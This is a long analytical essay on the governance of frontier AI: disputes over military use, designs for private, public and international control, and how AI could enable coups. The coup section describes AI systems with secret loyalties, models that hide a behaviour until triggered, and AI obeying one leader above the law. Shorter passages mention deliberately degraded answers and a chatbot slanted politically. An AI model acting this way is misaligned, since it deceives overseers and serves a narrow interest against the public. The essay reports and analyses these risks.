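Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a different argument in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Department of War use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use it for anything lawful, and responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* treats this as a conflict over who holds power. The steps of the argument are of different kinds:

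| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Law works only where someone has the power to enforce it. | Description |
| Nuclear weapons limit what others can do to their owner, so the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. | Description |
| AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so. | Forecast |
| A company that controls such AI and sets terms for the army is building a power base that could rival the state. | Description, if the forecast is right |
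| The government will make the company submit, destroy it or remove its chief executive. | Prediction |
| An elected president and Congress should make these decisions, not a company executive. | Prescription |

Thompson takes the forecast from Amodei, who compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson accepts that current models are nowhere near rivalling the US military. He credits the prescription to Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and says his own argument does not depend on it. Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the armed forces. He argued that even a simple-sounding ban on autonomous weapons requires someone to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive, and that voters can't dismiss a supplier who gets those decisions wrong.

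Thompson does not call for public ownership. His argument requires only that the state have the final say over how it uses AI, which is possible even if the company stays wholly private. He wants Anthropic to survive as an American champion, and he thinks widely available open models are safer than a few closed ones. He is also uneasy about AI surveillance and wants Congress to pass new laws against its abuse.

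Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, thinks that Thompson slips from predicting state behavior to approving of it. Wiblin (2026) accepts that powerful states tend to crush rivals, but says it does not follow that they should, or that a company is wrong to resist. Thompson's text supports this criticism. He moves from saying what governments will do to saying that an independent power "simply isn't tolerable" for the United States, and later adds that he doesn't want an executive deciding such things. His reason for that preference is Luckey's argument about democracy, which he had earlier set aside.

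Wiblin also doubts that fear of a private superpower explains what the government did. He argues that a government with that fear would have made rules for the whole industry, asked Congress for new laws and tried to stop designs leaking to China. Instead, the government punished a single company over contract terms and offered its competitors looser terms. This objection undermines Thompson's account of the dispute more than his general point, and Wiblin says he more or less agrees that AI's power could justify government intervention.

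In reply to Luckey, Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use AI however it wants. The poll is weak evidence about who should decide, since elected governments often do things that most people oppose in polls. Wiblin's stronger argument is that democracy includes people's freedom to refuse work they think is wrong without the state ruining them for it.

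### Declining a sale and holding a veto

Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has more sympathy for the government's position. In an interview on the EconTalk podcast, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), he granted that Anthropic was in a sense using private power to set public policy. He said that if the two restrictions mattered so much, the company should have refused in 2024 to sell anything to the military until Congress wrote them into law.

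He still thought the punishment far out of proportion. The government regularly buys software with conditions on its use, and it can buy something else if it dislikes them. If it threatens to destroy the seller, every other company learns that it must accept whatever terms the government sets. Wiblin similarly says that most people would have accepted it if the Pentagon had simply ended the contract.

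A company can veto state action if nobody else can supply the technology the state needs, or if the company can switch it off in the middle of an operation. If the state can turn to another supplier, a company that declines a sale withholds only its own help. At the time of the dispute, Claude was the only large language model available on classified systems, which gave Anthropic something close to a veto. But that position resulted from procurement, and OpenAI soon agreed to supply its own models. Officials alleged that Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude during operations. Ball doubted this, and according to Wiblin the contract did not allow a sudden cut-off.

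Thompson's argument is stronger against a monopoly than against one of several developers, because a government refused by one of three capable suppliers can ask the others. A single private developer would have far more power to refuse, and a government would have more reason to take it over.

OpenAI's arrangement may restrict the military more than Anthropic's contract did. Ball describes a plan in which OpenAI controls how its models run and trains them to recognise and refuse illegitimate requests, such as mass surveillance. A model that refuses can stop the work at once, whereas a company whose contract is broken has to object and perhaps go to court. Whoever trained the model would then decide what counts as surveillance, which is the question Luckey raised.

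### If the government ignores courts or elections

Ball said he might have trusted the executive to govern AI in 1923, but has great trouble doing so now. He thinks presidents of both parties have weakened the limits on their power, and he expects the next president to do the same. He sees the courts as the only branch still working, and they rely on the executive to enforce their rulings. Companies worry him less because they do not have the state's monopoly on legitimate violence.

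"All lawful use" sounds less reassuring under such a government. Officials can buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant, and the law does not treat this as surveillance. Analysts had no time to study all these records, which protected most people, but AI removes that limit. As Ball describes it, the administration's position is that it decides for itself what is lawful until someone stops it. If nobody can, the president decides which uses the phrase allows.

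The security argument partly holds, because an autocrat has as much reason as a democrat to keep model weights away from spies and terrorists. But the guards and secrecy rules that keep spies out also keep out journalists, outside auditors and competitors. In Aschenbrenner's project, the chain of command would end with the president, so the system would be secure against nearly everyone except the president, who would be best placed to misuse it.

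Luckey's argument for legitimacy fails under a dictatorship, because it rests on the people's right "to elect and unelect" those who decide. Thompson's prediction that a government won't tolerate a rival power would still hold, since a dictator is even less likely to tolerate one. But if that prediction justified government control, it would also entitle a dictator to crush the company, which is a good reason not to treat it as a justification.

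Supporters of public ownership disagree about how much this problem matters. *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, says it is reasonable to doubt that a large public stake would produce good results, given the state of American democracy. The economist Dean Baker asks why progressives would give President Trump more power over companies. The People's Policy Project replies that Trump has already put pressure on the broadcaster CBS and shut down Anthropic's Fable model without the government owning a share of either company. Meanwhile, he has done little with the companies the government does own, such as the Postal Service, the railway company Amtrak and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company. His biggest intervention was to stop the Tennessee Valley Authority from outsourcing some computing jobs.

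The reply shows that private ownership gives a company limited protection from a determined president. But delivering letters and generating electricity are little use for watching or persuading people, so it doesn't show that public ownership of AI would be harmless. The think tank also praises state ownership for letting the government act without waiting years for a new law or rule, but that wait gives opponents time to organise and courts time to step in.

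The Sanders bill's safeguards depend on Congress putting forward independent candidates and on courts stopping the president from firing commissioners without cause. The dividend could continue even if both safeguards failed, because an autocrat might be glad to send everyone $1,000 a year. Ackerman's plan is more exposed to abuse by the president. He wants the people to win, but the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, and Hegseth had threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and weapons.

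Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan would at least divide power within the state. Local or regional bodies could own the data centres, so a president who wanted to misuse a public model might need computing power from owners who could refuse. Federal agencies would still supply the models, and Congress would have to be willing to supervise them.

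## The case for splitting control between companies, governments and other countries

Public ownership could move control of frontier AI from a few executives to a few officials. To avoid both outcomes, some people want to divide control so that whoever builds the most capable systems needs the consent of someone who can refuse it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Four designs would split control in different ways.

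| Design | Who builds | Who inspects | Who can stop a project | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised private development | Private companies | Government testers or licensed outside evaluators | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Investors and customers; developers also pay for evaluations |
| Public developer beside private ones | Companies and government staff | Government staff | Regulators for the companies, Congress for the public developer | Investors for the companies, taxpayers for the public developer |
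| Research commons | University and industry researchers | Not specified | Not specified, though funders could withdraw | Governments, philanthropists and companies |
| International project | One or more contracted companies | The member countries | Founding countries, by vote or by kill switch | Member countries and other investors |

### Private companies under public supervision

Amodei would regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Companies would still build and sell them, but outside testers would examine the most capable ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

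The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for any developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. To keep officials from using the agency against companies they dislike, Congress could make it sue developers instead of issuing orders. Emergency measures would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. Congress could also forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of a risk and let it step in only for listed reasons, such as a missing report, a biased evaluator, or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

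These limits would protect companies from officials, but they would also give the evaluators a lot of power, so it matters who picks and pays them. Anthropic warned in June that developers might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning the best ones at random. The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress is looser. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on their findings. Evaluators may still have a reason to be lenient under that rule, because they may want the developer to hire them again.

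*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Some bank supervisors already work this way. The evaluators could watch how a company trains its models as well as test the finished product. Anthropic committed to this whether or not its competitors did, and has since begun working with such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law.

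Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises the other four. Developers would have to assess the risks each time a frontier model entered training or internal use. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, which matters because a company can gain power from a model it never sells. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security. They would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

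Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of only 14, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports. The company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of models after AI begins to improve itself. Anthropic's rule would then add 84 days in total, and the recommended wait would add a year to a year and a half.

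A longer wait might also help preserve competition. Amodei notes that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, other developers could use the wait to catch up.

Amodei's list of four dangers doesn't include a seizure of power. A model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive might pass every test because it would be under control, though not under the public's control. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance of noticing this loyalty, but the law would not clearly require them to look for it.

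Amodei proposes separate safeguards against abuse by governments. He would have courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and ban the weapons' use inside the country. He would also stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk and give anyone facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's. For companies, beyond the safety rules, he mostly recommends internal bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the founders and staff can probably overrule. His plan would therefore restrain a president who misused AI more directly than a chief executive who did.

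### Whether supervisors would know enough

The US government has little practice at supervising technology companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare it to programmers who patch bad code instead of rewriting it. For decades it has stretched laws written for other industries to cover new technology, and it has never properly regulated the data, cloud and search businesses that AI now depends on. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. Anthropic concedes in its framework that outside evaluation is also immature.

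Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project doubts that expertise would be enough, arguing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Evaluators would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies might then carry on as before, but with official approval.

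This objection is harder to answer than a shortage of staff, because no agency can hire expertise that nobody has. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, because an inspector with access to a company's records can check whether the company used a new model for research on day 20 without judging whether the model is safe. But someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to apply.

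Other critics object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and asks whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei would at least leave the final decision to public bodies, and he says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. But the October draft bill would override some state AI laws. Congress may also write something quite different, since Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh notes in a second post.

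### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A developer that pauses alone gives its competitors an advantage, but developers that agree to pause together may break the law. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers with less. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei accepted in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason.

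On 12 September, the day that essay came out, Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and cite July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

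Public statements of support are not obviously an agreement, and the plaintiffs will have to persuade the court that these were. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down by its own choice or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Nick Rowley, their lead attorney, says that private and self-serving agreements between the most powerful technology companies should not control AI safety. His worry is reasonable even if the claim about subscriptions fails. Competitors that meet to agree on a safe pace could also agree to shut out newcomers or keep quiet about faults, and they would then stop checking one another.

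A law that imposed the same wait on every developer would solve the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other. As a quicker measure, Amodei also asked for the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them. That would let officials decide which competitors may cooperate and on what terms, so it would need limits of its own.

### A public developer beside the private ones

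*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, proposes that the US government build AI while private companies keep building it too. The government would own data centres, organise public data for training, develop models for national security and other public purposes, and hire the staff for this work.

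They consider the hiring critical. For years federal agencies have contracted out technical work, which has left them dependent on expensive consultants and led to failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website. Engineers who have trained a model for the government can tell when a company is overcharging for one or exaggerating what it can do. A public developer would therefore help reduce the lack of expertise that weakens Amodei's plan.

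Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate private AI companies rather like utilities, to protect competition and prevent abuses of power. Utility rules often require a company to serve its competitors on the same terms as its own businesses. Such a rule could stop Google, which sells computing capacity to Anthropic, from giving its own AI business better terms.

When they wrote, the United States was running a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and training. They thought it was too small and not truly public. Switzerland has since gone further with Apertus.

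A capable public model would also weaken companies' power to refuse the government. In the dispute over Claude, officials with a good model of their own would not have needed Anthropic's consent. People who think suppliers should not set military policy would welcome that, but it would also remove an obstacle for a president who wanted to spy on citizens. The public would gain an alternative if private developers raised prices or cut people off. But the government would be regulating its own project's competitors and might be tempted to favour the project.

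### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants to bring researchers from universities and industry together in a large open project. His July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, begins with a dispute over an Anthropic policy that let the company silently worsen its AI's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected and Anthropic dropped the policy. Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

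The commons would need about as much computing power as the leading developers have, access to the best existing models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. Konwinski hopes researchers could then study frontier AI without joining a secretive company. He compares the commons to the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it.

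The comparison is encouraging but not very close. A communication protocol costs almost nothing to copy, whereas Konwinski himself says a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train. He accepts that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that its researchers would respond to scarcity by looking for methods that the companies overlook. The commons would probably not compete with those companies for customers.

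The commons could still help expose developers' faults. Researchers who don't depend on a developer for their salaries have less to lose by publishing its faults, and some could become the independent evaluators that Amodei's plan lacks. They would need access to the companies' best models, though, and a company might not give its critics access unless a law required it. Konwinski also doesn't say who would inspect the commons or who could stop it from releasing something dangerous. He takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects unconditional openness, so the project would need someone with the authority to block a release.

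### An international project

People outside the United States have no vote in any American version of these three designs, even if American AI transforms their economies. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, safety standards and the benefits of AI. But each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so allies would still have no vote on what American developers build.

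Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would share the project with eight other founding members: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later, as could Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". Members would contract the work to one or more companies and share the profits in proportion to what they invested.

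Votes would be proportional to shareholdings. The United States would have 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and later buyers up to 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, so nothing could pass without its support, and it could make most decisions alone because they would need only a simple majority. Choosing the developer, deploying a model or setting limits on its values would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders. If all eight agreed, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to act without anyone else.

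Companies could buy shares but not vote with them, which may create a loophole. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, slightly over two-thirds. The founders' separate vote would then be the only voting rule constraining it.

The project's physical safeguards may matter more than its voting rules. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold a piece of the encrypted model weights, so a government would need pieces from others to unlock the model. Even a country like New Zealand, which could never outvote the United States, might be able to turn the machines off. Forethought suspects the Americans would refuse this, and offers a weaker version in which each founder can destroy only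 its own chips. A president determined to break the treaty would still have half the machines on American soil.

Forethought expects a coalition to resist dictatorship better than a single country would, because each member would demand protection from the others. But the coalition's project would have a near-monopoly. Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside it without its approval, which would remove much of the rivalry that Hadshar and Davidson want to preserve. The proposal tentatively favours a coalition, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and about concentrating more power than well-regulated private companies would. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its makers intend.

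The United States might accept such a project to share its costs and secure its supply of chips. The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could also threaten to withhold them. Countries without such leverage would get much less. The nine founders have roughly 9% of the world's people and would have 67% of the votes. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the shares and have to buy any more it wanted. If it did not join, it would get a share of the profits, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. Forethought accepts that the plan underrepresents most of humanity, but thinks it may still be the best available if the United States would not accept a plan that gave it less.

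## How a company head or a head of state could seize power with AI

Dividing control of frontier AI checks power only as long as nobody can seize all of it. People have often seized control of whole countries, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, the country's leader removes the limits on their own power one at a time.

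Mature democracies have seen very few military coups, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. In the Forethought study, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could end this protection if it outdoes the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, which was far beyond the systems of 2025. They think one person with such AI, either the president or the head of an AI company, might take over even a country like the United States.

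### Why a small force can be enough

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. To create that expectation, plotters capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on the lack of opposition to make the claim believable. Some have called the army's commanders together, told them that everyone in the room had already agreed, and waited to see whether anyone objected. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest prefers the old government, because none of those soldiers knows what the others will do.

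Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power if 10% of the military's AI systems obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing. A safety rule that made military AI stand aside whenever officials disagreed about who was in charge would therefore be risky, because it would help anyone who had a few systems that didn't follow it.

### Three risk factors

Forethought describes three changes that would let someone seize power with few human helpers. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one leader above the law and institutions.

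AI systems could become loyal to a single person without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's examples, an army under threat from a rival hurries to buy robots that replace soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations they will carry out illegal orders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. That arrangement no longer works once AI replaces the operators too.

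Even honest people would find it hard to write a better rule for whom the AI should obey. Leaders have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis officials may disagree about what the law requires. Designers could train the AI to defer to a court, but then the judges could use it to seize power.

The second risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI system serves someone covertly, as a spy would. Forethought worries most about company heads, who might build such a loyalty into the AI systems that do their company's research. Those systems could pass it on to later ones, including some that an army buys years afterwards, so the army's own tests might come too late. Researchers have already trained models to hide a behaviour until certain conditions arise, but in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

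The third factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who diverted 1% of a developer's computing power to plotting might have the equivalent of a million very capable people working on it. Access could narrow as developers merge or drop out. Within a company, researchers can use the best models today because their work requires it, but they may lose that access if AI takes over the research. Developers also restrict access for security. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos kept a powerful hacking tool from criminals, but such decisions also mean that fewer people have these tools.

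The three factors reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it for advice on getting openly loyal systems approved, or use it to hide a system's loyalty too well for auditors with weaker AI to find. A secretly loyal system could also do its best work only for the leader it serves, giving that leader exclusive access to its full abilities even if everyone could use the system.

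### What each leader has and lacks

| | Head of state | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Commands the army | Has none, and would have to subvert the army or build a force |
| Legal authority | Can give orders to officials and declare emergencies | Can direct the company but not public officials |
| Access to the strongest AI | Depends on a developer | Has it before the public does |
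| Technical staff | Has few people who can train or check frontier AI | Has many, though AI may replace them |
| Whose help is needed | A developer's, and that of the officials who buy and approve military AI | That of staff or loyal AI inside the company, and of military buyers who don't know about the plot |
| Who would notice | Almost everyone, though they might be unable to stop it | Staff, auditors, competitors or military testers, any of whom could end the plot by exposing it |

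A president can act in the open. The US president is commander-in-chief, and nobody expects today's drones to check whether an order is legal, so a president could present a robot army's obedience as following the normal chain of command. Davidson thinks the framers of the Constitution clearly meant to limit this kind of control over the military. But they didn't foresee robot soldiers, and he isn't confident that the text forbids them to obey the president alone. During a confrontation with China, a president could dismiss objections as hypothetical.

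Opponents might have equally good AI and still lose, because they can't install their own software on the army's robots. Davidson therefore thinks singular loyalty could be enough for an executive coup, even if the president had no better strategic advice than anyone else. He is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. The obvious use for that access would be to get loyal systems into the army.

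A president would still need a developer to supply the AI. Davidson expects that if several companies are competing, they will be in a weak position to refuse a government demand for models without safeguards. The 2026 dispute over Claude gives this some support, since OpenAI agreed to supply the military soon after Anthropic refused the military's terms, though OpenAI set limits of its own. Congress is another obstacle, because it has a large say in what the military buys and its members have good reason not to pay for an army that could remove them from office.

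A company head has the technology from the start but must hide the plan until it is too late to stop. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the company head needs no access to the army. The company automates its research and then most other work, replaces its staff, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. This would require the company to have an enormous industrial lead and the government to see the factories being built and not act.

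Planting a secret loyalty in the army's systems would take fewer resources, but Davidson sees several ways for it to fail. Someone might invent a better test for hidden loyalties five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Employees might find traces of the loyalty in the training records. The company's main model would probably not control drones directly. Armies would use hundreds of specialised systems, and the loyalty would have to reach enough of them without being noticed by contractors and security officers looking for Chinese sabotage.

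Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggests another reason for a company head to hesitate. If an AI can hide its loyalty from the world, it may also be hiding something from its maker. Davidson replies that the company could keep some tests private, so the AI would never have learned to pass them. But he accepts that a plotter would need to get the company's AI into the army faster than competitors did, and that a leader who feared losing control of it might not dare.

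The head of state seems to have the easier path. Each step can pass for policy, and a president whose attempt fails can try again, whereas one discovered attempt could ruin a chief executive. The company head's main advantage is having fewer people watching at the start. Boards and staff are unreliable checks, and Davidson sees few effective limits on the heads of AI companies today.

### If the two worked together

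If a chief executive and a president worked together, each could supply what the other lacks. The chief executive would not have to trick the army into buying disloyal systems, because the president could order the purchase and classify the details. The president would not have to force a reluctant developer to cooperate, or rely on officials who can't tell what a model will do. Neither would have a reason to expose the other. A company that would normally object to an illegal request would be helping to fulfil it, and the government's inspectors would answer to the president.

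An ordinary secret contract could be enough for a company head and a head of state to seize power together, without a merger or a formal state project. Soldiers, judges and rival developers could still oppose them. If the company is one of three leading developers, the other two could examine its systems, but if it is the only developer, there is no rival to do so.

A president and a chief executive who tried to seize power together would also have trouble trusting each other. The president could not easily check whether the AI secretly obeyed the chief executive, and the chief executive could not easily stop the president from seizing the company. In a fictional story by Forethought, the US government puts all frontier AI under a project led by Dr Nathan Reeves, who makes its systems secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has the army's robots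 surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Distrust might prevent some alliances, but it would not help the public much once one had formed, because whoever won a quarrel between the two would control both the army and the AI.

### How Amodei ranks the threats

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, ranks the groups he most fears could use AI to seize or keep power. He considers how much access each has to AI, how much political power it starts with and whether it has a history of repression. His order is:

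1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs.
2. Democracies with strong AI. Amodei wants them to have AI weapons and intelligence tools to resist autocracies. But AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own people. He adds that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.
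3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres. Most can't build frontier AI, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run it there.
4. AI companies. They train the models, know the most about using them and reach up to hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or very suspicious. They could still use their products to indoctrinate customers.

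Like the comparison above, the ranking puts governments ahead of companies, but it covers more than coups. The Chinese Communist Party already rules without competitive elections, so it ranks first mostly because of the risk that AI will make an existing dictatorship permanent. Davidson also thinks China and Russia are at very high risk, because their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps in an executive coup.

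Amodei's order for the last two is harder to defend. A company can run AI and develop better AI, whereas a government that seizes a data centre gets only the ability to run it. He ranks companies lower only because he also counts political power and past repression, but a company could gain political power by allying with a president. He seems aware of this, since he calls for limits on companies' ties to governments.

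Amodei runs one of the companies he ranks last and admits that ranking them is awkward. The Decoder reports that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. In a later paper, Anthropic again warns about the Chinese Communist Party being close to the AI frontier and asks for tighter controls on Chinese developers' access to computing power. Those controls would also hold back Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make Amodei wrong about China's surveillance.

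### Elections that stop mattering

In an executive coup, democracy may not end on any single day. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when voters elected Hugo Chávez, who promised socialist reform. Over the next decade or two, the government removed nearly all the checks on its power. It created a new legislature of doubtful legality and pressured judges into accepting it. In Hungary during the 2010s, Viktor Orbán pressured the media and changed the electoral system. Leaders who do this usually have an excuse for each step, such as public order or a foreign threat.

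AI could make this kind of erosion easier. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to tell who is responsible, but it does not create them. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could enforce minor laws strictly against opponents and ignore everyone else's offences. Replacing an electoral commission's staff with loyal AI would remove people who might refuse to falsify a result. Amodei says the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could then work out who was disloyal.

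Changing the US system of government by legal means would be slow. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and senators serve six-year terms. Davidson finds it hard to see how eroding checks and balances could, by itself, quickly give a small group absolute power there. He thinks a president might instead weaken the checks just enough to rush through an automated army with poor safeguards, then use that army to seize power.

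Hadshar gives slow changes more weight than Davidson does. In the coup-free scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, party insiders increasingly leave the choice of candidates to AI from large technology companies, and the AI favours people who approve of what those companies are doing. Voters still choose between candidates but never see the ones who would have challenged the companies.

Using a chatbot to influence politics suits a company head better than a coup does, because it needs no soldiers and perhaps no crime or even a plan. Davidson says that Elon Musk has already altered the instructions of the chatbot Grok to promote political views Musk likes, and he thinks many company heads would be tempted to use their influence in this way. Slanting a chatbot's answers gives a company head much less power than ruling a country, but customers may not notice it, and a court would have trouble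 finding a law that it breaks.

### What sceptics can say

If strong AI spreads quickly, nobody will have exclusive access to it. Even two independent developers would help, since the army could let one company's AI shut down robots controlled by the other's. In April 2025 Forethought expected the number of leading developers to shrink, but as of December 2026 the three companies it named are still in front. This modestly supports the sceptics, although AI that improves itself could still put one of the three far ahead.

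The spread of powerful AI gives less protection against a head of state. Amodei points out that even if several countries had equally strong AI, each government could still use it to control its own people, who would have nothing comparable. Spread also brings other dangers, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that widespread powerful AI may be harder to monitor and govern.

Physical limits are another reason for doubt. A developer can copy software in moments, but building robots and drones takes factories, materials and time. Armies also buy new technology slowly, partly because existing suppliers don't want to be replaced. Hadshar replies that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years under the pressure of war. She would prefer steady progress to years of slow progress followed by a rush, because an army that rushed would have had little practice at checking AI. Physical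 limits are a serious obstacle for a company head who has to build a force from nothing, but less so for a president who already has an army and needs to automate only part of it.

The public might also refuse to cooperate. In Ghana, military rulers once gave power back to a more democratic government after widespread dissatisfaction with how they ran the country. Davidson accepts that a coup in the United States today would cause uproar and bring the country to a halt. Even with robots that fire on crowds, the new ruler could not restart it without AI that could do the strikers' jobs. Public refusal is therefore a strong check for as long as the economy depends on human work. It would be weaker if people believed that resistance was hopeless, and coup plotters try to convince them that it is.

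Sceptics can also point out that no company has ever taken over a major state with its own products. The nearest cases are the "banana republics", poor countries where American fruit companies helped arrange coups. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to seize power. He says this is because soldiers have to use the weapons and several suppliers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant developer could remove the need for a conspiracy between suppliers. If his explanation is right, the lack of a precedent is reassuring only while armies need soldiers and buy from several suppliers.

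The argument that AI could enable a coup combines facts about the past with forecasts about technology:

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A small part of an army can take a country | Historical coups |
| Elected leaders can dismantle the checks on their power | Cases such as Venezuela |
| AI can change people's political opinions | Early experiments, including one on Reddit that Davidson described from memory |
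| A model can hide a loyalty from determined investigators | Forecast, based on simple laboratory demonstrations |
| Machines can replace soldiers and striking workers | Forecast |
| One developer will move far ahead of the others | Forecast |
| A company head would attempt a coup | Mostly guesswork about motives |

An executive coup depends on fewer of the forecasts coming true. Heads of state have attempted such coups many times, and they don't require AI with hidden loyalties or a dominant developer. An AI-enabled one would still require machines that can do the work of at least some soldiers.

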